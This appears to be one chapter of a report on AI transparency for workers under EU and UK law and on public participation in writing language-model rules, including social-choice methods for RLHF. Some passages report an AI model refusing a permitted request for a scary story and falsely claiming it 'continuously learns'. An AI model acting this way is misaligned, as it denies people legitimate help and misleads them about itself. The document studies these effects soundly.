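Three European Union (EU) laws are relevant to what representatives need to know about an AI system, and national laws such as Germany's add to them. Aloisi and De Stefano explain how the EU laws fit together, as does Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, a Swedish union lawyer, in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026).

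| Law | Whom it covers | Information or help | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People whose personal data an organisation processes | Information about the use of their data; protection from fully automated decisions with significant effects | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act | People affected by high-risk AI, including most AI that carries out an employer's functions | Documentation, transparency and human oversight | Human oversight of algorithmic management due from December 2027 |
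| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Information about automated systems; explanation and human review of decisions; consultation and expert help for representatives | National laws due on 2 December 2026, but most countries were late |
| Works Constitution Act (Germany) | Employees who have a works council | Information and some rights of consent; an outside expert on AI | In force |
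| Quality Jobs Act (EU) | Probably employees in general | Not yet settled | Still a plan at the end of November |

The GDPR covers the most people. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a decision can count as automated even if a person takes part but has no real influence on the result. The case concerned a bank loan, but OnLabor suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a manager who approves whatever promotion list an algorithm produces. Regulators have also applied data protection law to platform work. In 2021 Italy's authority fined two delivery companies, Deliveroo and Foodinho, because their systems scored riders without enough transparency or opportunity to object. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

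Data protection rights belong mainly to individuals and concern personal data more than objectives. A worker may receive every score the company holds on them and still not learn whether the system makes more errors about colleagues with the same accent. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets. Outside employment, a rejected loan applicant has data protection rights but usually no elected representative who could collect other applicants' rejections and look for a pattern.

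The AI Act puts most of its duties on developers. As passed in 2024, it requires them to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but representatives learn much less from this notice than they would from the developer's instructions. The Act also doesn't cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. This may exclude some schedulers that follow a fixed formula, even though they can overload a picker just as badly.

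The Platform Work Directive comes closest to covering the records listed above. Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers and consult representatives before changing them. Representatives may choose an expert to help them when they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. But a directive generally binds private companies only after a country writes it into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so as of 1 December 2026, and that Germany had not published a draft. Wang adds that some self-employed people count as business users under another EU law, so they lose the directive's right to a review and must rely on that law's weaker rules on rankings and complaints.

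German works councils already have a right to an expert. A 2021 reform treats an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council no longer has to argue with the employer about whether it needs one. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee. The food-delivery council used this right and still struggled to get information, so expert help seems less useful when management controls what the expert can examine. Workers without a works council cannot use this right.

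The Quality Jobs Act could extend similar protection to ordinary employees. Demand for it may be considerable, since 42 per cent of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management, according to an October 2026 survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas for possible action. The consultation of unions and employers' organisations ended on 28 September. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) cautioned that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas.

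Aloisi and De Stefano want the proposed law to give workers and their representatives the right to know which systems an employer uses and what data and criteria important decisions are based on. At the end of November, Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, still hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text.

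None of these EU laws protects staff in the British call centres. Pannini and Benassi note that the United Kingdom has no law specifically on AI. Union safety representatives can rely on the 1977 regulations, but only for the health and safety consequences of new technology. They could plausibly ask about stress caused by call scoring, but would have a weaker claim to information about its effect on bonuses.

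### Trade secrets, gaming and technical difficulty

Companies have real reasons to keep some details private. A developer may have spent years refining a model that a competitor could copy from a full description. Privacy International argues that collective agreements should give workers access to the important information, confidentially if necessary. Safety representatives already work under such terms in countries that have ratified Convention 155.

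However, a representative who must keep the weights confidential can't ask colleagues whether they make sense, even though the colleagues were meant to be consulted because they know the work. It is therefore better to limit what is confidential. A competitor would learn little from the number of successful appeals, the dates of updates or the fact that a warehouse system maximises items per hour, but the model's code and training data could be valuable.

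A more difficult objection is that people may game a system once they know how it works. Suppose call-scoring software awards points whenever a worker uses the customer's name. Workers who find this out may repeat the name six times a call, raising their scores but irritating customers. Disclosure has then shown that the criterion is a poor proxy for good service, which the company should fix. The same argument does not work for a system that detects fake reviews, because fraudsters who know exactly what it looks for can avoid detection even if it measures the right things. As Wang explains, EU rules address this problem by requiring platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters but not details that would help people manipulate the results.

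This compromise would let a representative discuss the target and most of the inputs. It works less well when the dispute is about a threshold. Pickers cannot sensibly argue about a daily lifting limit without knowing whether it is 3,500 or 5,000 kg, and knowing the figure would hardly help them cheat. Secrecy also does not stop people from adapting to a system. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. If refusals on safety grounds did not count against them, telling them so would make them safer.

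Some models are hard for anyone to explain, even the people who built them. Privacy International recommends that companies admit this when it is true, and explain how they built the model and how they check its results for bias. Companies could also show how similar inputs lead to different outputs. For a call-scoring system, an expert could take 200 transcripts, have speakers with two different accents read each one aloud, and compare the scores. A consistent gap would suggest that the system penalises one of the accents, although the readers might also differ in speed or tone. The expert could run this test without seeing the code, but would need permission to use the system and enough time and money.

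## Turning public input into rules for a language model

If an expert runs that test and finds that call-scoring software penalises an accent, somebody still has to write a rule that corrects the fault, and the developer has to make the system follow it. The clearest attempts to do this with public input come from companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Part of a chatbot's specification is rules written in ordinary English, so people with no technical training can propose and vote on them.

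Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its rules a constitution and trains models on them with a method called Constitutional AI. In the version it used in 2023, a model produces two responses to each of many prompts. A second model, the grader, picks the response that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training then rewards the first model for producing the kind of response the grader picks. In an older method, paid crowdworkers compared the responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the crowdworkers' choices.

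Anthropic's employees put together Claude's constitution. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had already run public assemblies on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to produce another one. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on principles gathered from the public.

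### Choosing participants and collecting statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 people who resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The company's data did not allow the team to match the sample by race.

People could take part only if they had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, many participants were confused and some submitted nonsense. The team assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But someone can hear of a product without reading about it or discussing it, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

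The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team wrote 21 statements to get them started, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the statements with each other. Huang and colleagues suggest discussion could have produced more considered views.

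The Collective Intelligence Project kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that training on a constitution could not achieve. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, says the moderators also rejected a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. The proposal would have limited who could use AI, and a constitution contains only rules for the model's behaviour. Participants who worried mainly about who would use the system, or for what, therefore had little influence through this process.

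### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis placed the participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted, then divided them into clusters. It found two opinion groups, with roughly two-thirds of the participants in one and a third in the other. The team scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the levels of agreement in the groups:

$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$.

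GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ votes "agree". A "pass" lowers the score because it is not a vote to agree.

If 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. A statement with 65 and 60 per cent agreement scores $0.65 \times 0.6 = 0.39$ and ranks higher. A simple count of votes would reverse the order, because about 67 per cent of all participants agree with the first statement and 63 per cent with the second.

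To set a cut-off score, the team then counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the top-scoring public statements until they also contained 95 ideas. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70. To reach it, a statement needed about 85 per cent agreement in each group, or at least 72 per cent in one group if everyone in the other agreed. Both invented statements would have scored well below it.

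*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller opinion group better than that description implies, since the larger group could not get a statement accepted on its own. The drawback is that contested questions are left out. One statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough agreement across the groups, so the constitution does not settle which comes first. A chatbot will still get questions where the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and write that these need much more human input.

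### Rewriting statements as principles

The team merged statements that expressed similar ideas. For example, three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it independently. But repetition can also show how much people care about something. Anthropic writes that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is not sure it made the right choice.

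The remaining statements had to fit the form the grader uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which seems harmless. Other changes were larger. For example, a participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the moderators expanded into a full sentence. Under the corresponding principle, the grader chooses the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users".

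The participant had asked for a constraint, but the principle expresses a preference between two responses, so the grader must choose one even if both are harassing. The grader also judges how users would see the chatbot's behaviour instead of whether the chatbot harasses people. The team considered putting each statement unchanged into a standard template, but preferred to stay close to a style that had already worked in training.

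### How the public's rules differed from Anthropic's

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58. By the team's count, about half of the concepts overlapped. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on showing all sides of an issue, and more of them described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. They also included making responses accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. This seems to be the kind of omission that wider participation is meant to catch.

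The constitution written by Anthropic's employees covered some things that the public one, based on input from a sample of Americans, left out. It required the model to avoid appearing to give medical, legal or financial advice, and to prefer responses suitable for children. It also gave more protection to people outside the United States, with four principles concerning people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds. The team's starting statements for the public included one about respecting non-Western perspectives and one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities, but neither became a principle in the public constitution.

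### How the trained models behaved

The team trained one model on each constitution, called them the Public model and the Standard model, and compared them. The two Elo scores in the table come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
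| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The Public model performed about as well as the Standard model in language, mathematics and helpfulness. The raters found the Standard model slightly more harmless, a difference that Huang and colleagues call "only just" significant. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

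The bias test, BBQ, asks questions that the text does not give enough information to answer. For instance, a question describes a disabled and a non-disabled applicant and asks which of them was bad at the job. A biased model guesses in line with the stereotype. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, and the gap was largest for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the overall difference as "clear but small" and suggests that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

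The Public model's answers to opinion polls were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People who hold strong political views can still want a chatbot to stay out of politics, so training a model to follow the public's rules is different from training it to imitate the public's opinions.

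The team also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. The Public model explained at length why the moon landings were real, while the Standard model gave no view. But when the team asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. The public's constitution required the grader to prefer the "least scary" response, which is sensible for most conversations but unhelpful when someone asks for a scary story.

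Another principle favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve". The Standard model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new information. The public's constitution contained several principles about honesty, but they did not prevent the Public model's false claim. These hand-picked examples show that people can approve a rule almost unanimously without foreseeing its effects in training, but they do not show how common such side effects were.

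### What the comparison can show

Huang and colleagues kept everything except the constitutions the same for both models, including the training data, settings and random seeds. They can therefore attribute differences in behaviour to the constitutions with some confidence, but it is harder to say which feature of a constitution caused those differences.

The public's principles differed from Anthropic's in source, but they were also shorter, more numerous and more often positive. The team had merged repeated ideas in the public's statements but not in Anthropic's principles, so the word "harmless" appeared six times in the Standard constitution. The public's statements had also passed a test of agreement between opinion groups, which nobody applied to Anthropic's principles. Any of these differences might have reduced bias, and perhaps Anthropic's employees could have reduced it as much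 by editing their own document.

More training runs could separate some of these explanations. The team could rewrite Anthropic's principles in the public's style and train a third model on them. If its bias fell as far as the Public model's, the style would be a likely cause. A fourth model, trained on statements drawn at random from the 275, could test the effect of selecting for agreement. The team could also retrain the Public model without the accessibility principle and see whether the disability bias returned.

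Anthropic used the same training prompts for both constitutions and calls this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. If few of the prompts concerned disability, for example, a principle about disability would seldom affect which response the grader chose. The comparison might therefore understate the effect the public's rules could have.

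None of the tests directly measured whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write such documents, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows a particular principle. The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on rules from the public without measurably reducing the model's ability. It is weaker evidence that the public knew about harms the developer had missed, and the best candidate for an example is the principle on accessibility.

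### Inferring rules from rankings

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and the company reported a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries, all able to read English and a third living in the United States.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to propose rules or read the Spec. A separate AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

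People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would match people's choices about half the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

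Ranking examples avoids some of the problems of the 2023 experiment. Somebody who has just read a refusal to tell a ghost story might reconsider a rule against scary responses. But the company chooses the examples, and someone has to infer the rule from the rankings. If most people prefer a frank answer about mixing two medicines to a refusal, they may want the chatbot to answer every medical question or only those where ignorance is dangerous, and their ranking doesn't show which.

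OpenAI tried two ways of inferring rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher cannot read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

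OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that a participant looking at one conversation would not see, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but the review also left the company to decide which public preferences counted.

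OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not confirm that it had understood their input. Its report on the exercise also includes no test of whether its chatbots behaved differently under the revised rules. Such a test was probably feasible, because *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already reported that the company's models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment.

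### Anthropic's public input in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. It differs greatly from the list of principles in the 2023 experiment. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, describes it as an extended explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways.

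*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Willison (2026), in a blog post, counted fifteen external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic has described this process as seeking feedback from people in different fields and traditions, which is much narrower than a public vote. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process that would signal broad consent.

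Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, argues that publishing a constitution lets people see what a company intends, respond to it and tell a flaw from a deliberate choice. Carlsmith also considers such a document more important for creating and grading training data than for instructing the model. Members of the public can now criticise the text that shapes this data, but the company has no standing obligation to answer them. A constitution written as long arguments may also be harder to vote on. People can accept or reject a one-line principle on Polis, but they may agree with a long argument's conclusion and object to one of its reasons.

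In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company asked how good character forms and what it would mean for an AI to be good. It hoped the answers "might inform" the constitution, but announced no changes to it.

One conversation did lead to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character had talked about mentors who help people keep to their values under pressure. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When they built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour was markedly less common on several internal tests. The researchers had not yet worked out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much came from pausing to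 use it. Of Anthropic's 2026 projects described here, this is the only one with a reported measurement of behaviour, and it tested a new tool rather than a new rule.

In December 2025 Anthropic also sought its users' views on a much larger scale, using an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of them, in 159 countries and 70 languages, about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes a technical support specialist in the United States who lost a job because the employer wanted to use AI instead. This person was harmed as a worker, and no rule about how a chatbot talks to its users would have prevented that. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the web page of the team that does such research, states that the team's findings feed into changes to Claude's behaviour and into new evaluations, but it describes this work only in general terms and does not identify a rule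 that changed because of the interviews.

### Professionals who write rules for their own field

Some researchers think collecting opinions from a large sample is the wrong way to involve people. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) object that this merely "sources" values from a population and combines them mathematically. The people who supplied the values then have little control over how the developer interprets them.

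Enni and colleagues worked with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a language-model interface. In one workshop, the editors discussed how AI might change the way readers find knowledge. Before another workshop, each editor worked alone with text a language model had produced, and the group then discussed it. From this work, the editors developed an "editorial standard", a document that sets out the conditions AI-written text should meet. They can revise it as the system and their own practice change.

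The method relies on the idea that professionals often recognise a bad text more easily than they can say what makes it bad. Editors asked to state their standards in the abstract may recite official policy, but when shown a misleading paragraph they can point to the sentence they would cut. Similarly, the pickers in the Danish warehouses might find it easier to criticise a day's schedule than to name the right lifting limit.

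Editors have a stake in the rules because AI summaries threaten their role. They might favour rules that protect readers from errors, or rules that keep editors necessary, and the two will often overlap. The summaries also affect readers, including students who would like simpler explanations than an editor finds acceptable. The study examined how editors could take part in alignment, and was not designed to test whether their standard served readers better than one written by the developers.

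For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) used personal academic networks to recruit 12 researchers from different disciplines who use language models as assistants. For two weeks before the study's workshops, the participants kept diaries of responses that did not fit their needs, noting what they had asked for, how the response went wrong and what they did about it.

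Participants mostly described unexpected answers, failed tasks and breaches of social expectations. Few of the problems looked like abstract ethical violations. In four workshops of about three hours each, participants connected these incidents to values such as research integrity and sustainability, then designed ways to intervene. Their ideas included sliders and maps for adjusting the model, and some wanted the option not to use it at all. Nobody retrained a model, so the study cannot show whether these ideas would have improved its behaviour.

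The diaries may be the most useful part of the study for other workplaces. A call-centre worker who notes each disputed score the day it appears will have better evidence than one who tries to remember a year's worth.

### A sample of the public and the people most affected

Even a representative sample of the public can miss the people a system harms most. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a condition that affects one adult in 5,000. A random sample of 1,002 adults has about an 18 per cent chance of including anyone with that condition. Tens of thousands of interviews would probably include several such people, but only if they used the chatbot.

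Being in the sample may not be enough either. Suppose 10 per cent of participants belong to a group that a proposed rule would harm, and they are spread evenly across the two opinion groups in the 2023 experiment. If all of them reject the rule and everyone else accepts it, the rule scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, well above the cut-off. Polis groups people by how they vote on all the statements, so its groups may not match the groups a rule would affect. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, because of concerns about privacy and about claiming to speak for those groups. That made it harder to notice if a popular rule was unpopular with the people it mattered to most.

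Anthropic considered recruiting through organisations such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but decided that a national sample was a reasonable and manageable first step. Members of those organisations would have had more experience of some harms, although people who work in AI may have little in common with a loan applicant or a courier. For a general-purpose chatbot, sampling the public is a defensible way to choose default behaviour. A system that screens tenants or schedules nurses affects a smaller, more identifiable group, so its developer could recruit from that group directly and decide how much weight to give those most exposed.

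## Whose voice counts and how conflicting demands are combined

A factory's payroll lists nearly everyone its safety committee protects. The workers can elect a representative, question them during a break and choose somebody else next time. Affected people outside a workplace often cannot elect or question a representative this way. Tenants rejected by screening software may not know that software was involved, let alone who else it rejected. Hospital patients may depend on a booking system for a few weeks and never again. Nobody has a list of the pedestrians who will cross in front of a self-driving car next year.

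A developer who wants to hear from affected people has to decide who will speak for them and how to combine what they say when they disagree.

### Choosing representatives for people who never meet

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) lists several ways to choose a smaller group when a developer cannot ask everyone. The developer can draw a representative sample, or affected people can elect an assembly or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to represent them. Developers and public bodies also consult advocacy groups or invite anyone interested.

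| Method | Whom it tends to leave out | To whom the participants answer |
|---|---|---|
| Election | People missing from the electoral roll; minorities too small to win a seat | The voters, who can replace them |
| Random selection | People who decline; small groups, by chance | Nobody |
| Advocacy groups | People with no organisation behind them | Members, boards and funders |
| Open invitation | People who lack time or never hear of it | Nobody |

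Election gives affected people the most control, but it needs a list of voters and some continuing contact between voters and their representatives. Random selection needs only a list, and the people selected owe nothing to the developer or to a campaign. But a random panel, like a national sample, can miss the group most at risk. Organisers can reserve seats for that group, but only if they already know which group the system harms.

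*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied a municipal algorithm with city staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. The organisations and ombudsmen stood in for the citizens whom the algorithm affects, because they understood its likely effects. They can also build expertise over several years, which a rejected tenant has little reason to do. But citizens who dislike what an ombudsman says on their behalf usually cannot vote the ombudsman out.

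*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montréal to adapt an image generator to local ideas of inclusive public space. At a workshop, residents compared the adapted model's images with those of the original. They preferred the adapted model in 700 judgments and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100. Discarding the neutral answers would have raised the adapted model's support from 33 to 70 per cent. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that the question needs more discussion.

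An open invitation is cheap and can reach millions of people, but the organisers know little about who replies. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used answers from Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars, and warned that its visitors might be poorly informed or answer hastily. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that the usual quality checks, such as contracts and test questions, are not feasible with anonymous users.

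These strengths suggest a division of labour. Advocacy groups seem best placed to identify a harm and propose a remedy, while a random sample gives a better estimate of how many people would accept the remedy's drawbacks.

### A rule that helps 90 people and harms 10

Suppose a hospital's booking software serves 100 patients, and the hospital is considering a rule that lets the software move appointments at short notice. Ninety patients would wait less and gain 1 each. Ten depend on transport they must book in advance, so they would miss appointments and lose 8 each. In a second version, the ten lose 12 each.

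| Method of deciding | Ten patients lose 8 each | Ten patients lose 12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept, 90 to 10 | Accept, 90 to 10 |
| Sum of gains and losses | Accept, +10 | Reject, −30 |
| Protection of the worst-off | Reject | Reject |

A majority vote counts how many people gain or lose, but not how much. The sum includes the amounts, but someone has to measure a missed appointment and a shorter wait on the same scale. The last row assumes that all patients start equally well off. A strict version of that method would reject the rule even if the ten lost only 0.1 each and the other 90 gained 100. The cross-group formula from the 2023 constitution experiment would protect the ten only if they also formed a distinct voting group.

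The ten patients may be able to suggest a better rule instead of only voting yes or no. They could propose that the software never move a patient who has booked transport. Suppose this reduces the gain of the other 90 to 0.8 each, because the software has fewer slots to rearrange, and the loss of the ten to 1 each. The total is then $90 \times 0.8 - 10 \times 1 = 62$, which is better than the original rule in either version of the case. Yet the 90 would still vote for the original rule, since it gives them 1 instead of 0.8.

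More generally, let $L$ be each exposed patient's loss under the original rule, $l$ the loss that remains under the constraint, and $g$ the gain that each of the other patients keeps. The constraint gives a higher total than the original rule if

$10(L - l) > 90(1 - g)$.

With $L = 8$ and $l = 1$, this holds as long as the majority keeps more than about 22 per cent of its gain. A constraint therefore does better than a vote when a few people bear a large loss that the others can prevent by giving up little of their own gain. The people who bear that loss are also the most likely to think of the constraint, because the other patients have no reason to learn how hospital transport works.

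A veto is cruder, because if the ten could block the rule, the total would be zero, which is better than −30 but worse than +10. They might also exaggerate, as the delivery drivers did in the earlier example, and claim to lose 12 when they lose 8. The hospital can fairly easily check whether a patient has booked transport, but not how much a missed appointment matters to that patient. If many small groups each obtain a constraint, the software may have no acceptable schedule left.

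A minority can have a proportionate share of influence when there are many decisions to make. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for public budgeting in which a citizens' committee helps set the parameters and participants then get virtual budgets to spend on projects. Each participant later receives a receipt showing how the method spent their budget. Ten per cent of the voters could direct roughly ten per cent of the money this way, but the same approach would not work for a single booking rule, which cannot be divided among voters.

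### Why no voting method is neutral

With more than two options, the choice of voting method matters even if everyone votes honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked Pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest result, A over B, and B wins.

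This example belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. Its best-known result is Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Suppose a method must produce a consistent group ranking of three or more options, whatever rankings people submit. It must rank A above B if everyone does, and its ranking of A against B must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only methods that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

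The theorem means that designers have to give something up, not that group decisions are arbitrary or pointless. Conitzer and colleagues write that designers generally have to let views about other options affect the ranking of A against B. This gives power to whoever writes the list of options. Suppose 60 people prefer a chatbot's cautious answer and 40 prefer a frank one, so the cautious answer wins. The developer then adds a reworded copy of the frank answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. Under the Borda count, the cautious answer gets $60 \times 2 = 120$ points and the frank one gets $60 \times 1 + 40 \times 2 = 140$. The frank answer now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. People with a right to vote on an AI system's rules would therefore also need some control over which proposals reach the ballot.

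### The case for using social choice theory in alignment

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the chatbot's responses. A "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this process already combines conflicting preferences, but in a way that is hard to see. They want developers to choose deliberately how to combine them.

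They expect a fairer system, fewer important omissions because more kinds of people contribute, and wider acceptance of the result. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, an explicit voting method combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the combined ranking. They also suggest building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, which could work for chatbots but not for a hospital that needs one booking rule. In their paper, they argue for research but do not test whether these methods produce better behaviour. Social choice theory also cannot determine whether the hospital should maximise the total or protect the ten patients.

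*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual training method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would when comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score. The method therefore tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. It is also sensitive to near-copies of responses, which language models produce in large numbers. Real reward models are less flexible, and some can score a response lower than one that every rater considers worse.

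A more serious problem for the ten patients is that a choice between two options does not show how strongly anyone feels. If each patient chooses the better option for them, the hospital sees a 90–10 split whether the ten lose 8 or 12, although the sum leads to opposite decisions. Halpern and colleagues review evidence that slightly richer questions could help, such as asking each person for two comparisons or for the best of three options. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

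Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit can be lost because of the missing information. They assume that people usually choose the response that benefits them more, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. If each person makes only one comparison, and someone with the strongest possible preference chooses the better response for them 99.3 per cent of the time, their formula implies that no training method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best achievable average benefit. The standard method guarantees even less, and its guarantee can become far worse when developers keep the trained model close to its starting point, as they usually do. These are worst cases, so a typical chatbot may do much better.

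Researchers have also tried to protect groups that a single reward model serves badly. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, each with different tastes. One shared reward model predicted the best-served group's choices with 56.2 per cent accuracy and those of the other two groups with about 40 per cent. With separate reward models, accuracy was between 63.5 and 73.1 per cent. The paper describes the best-served group as a majority, but the groups were the same size, so the experiment does not show that larger groups crowd out smaller ones.

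Another approach trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested this with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred concise ones. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20 per cent of the population. The ten patients in the hospital example would be half that share. *APPA* (2026) notes that training only for the worst-served group can stall once that group improves, and instead gives extra weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), similar weighting balanced fairness and performance better than using the average, the minimum or the maximum. But someone still has to sort people into groups first, and may not have thought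 to record which patients depend on transport.

### When people misreport their preferences

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any method that picks one winner when three or more options could win, unless one person dictates the result. In the example with 23 voters, C wins the Borda count by one point. If two of the nine people who rank B first move C from second place to last, C falls to 23 points and B wins with 24.

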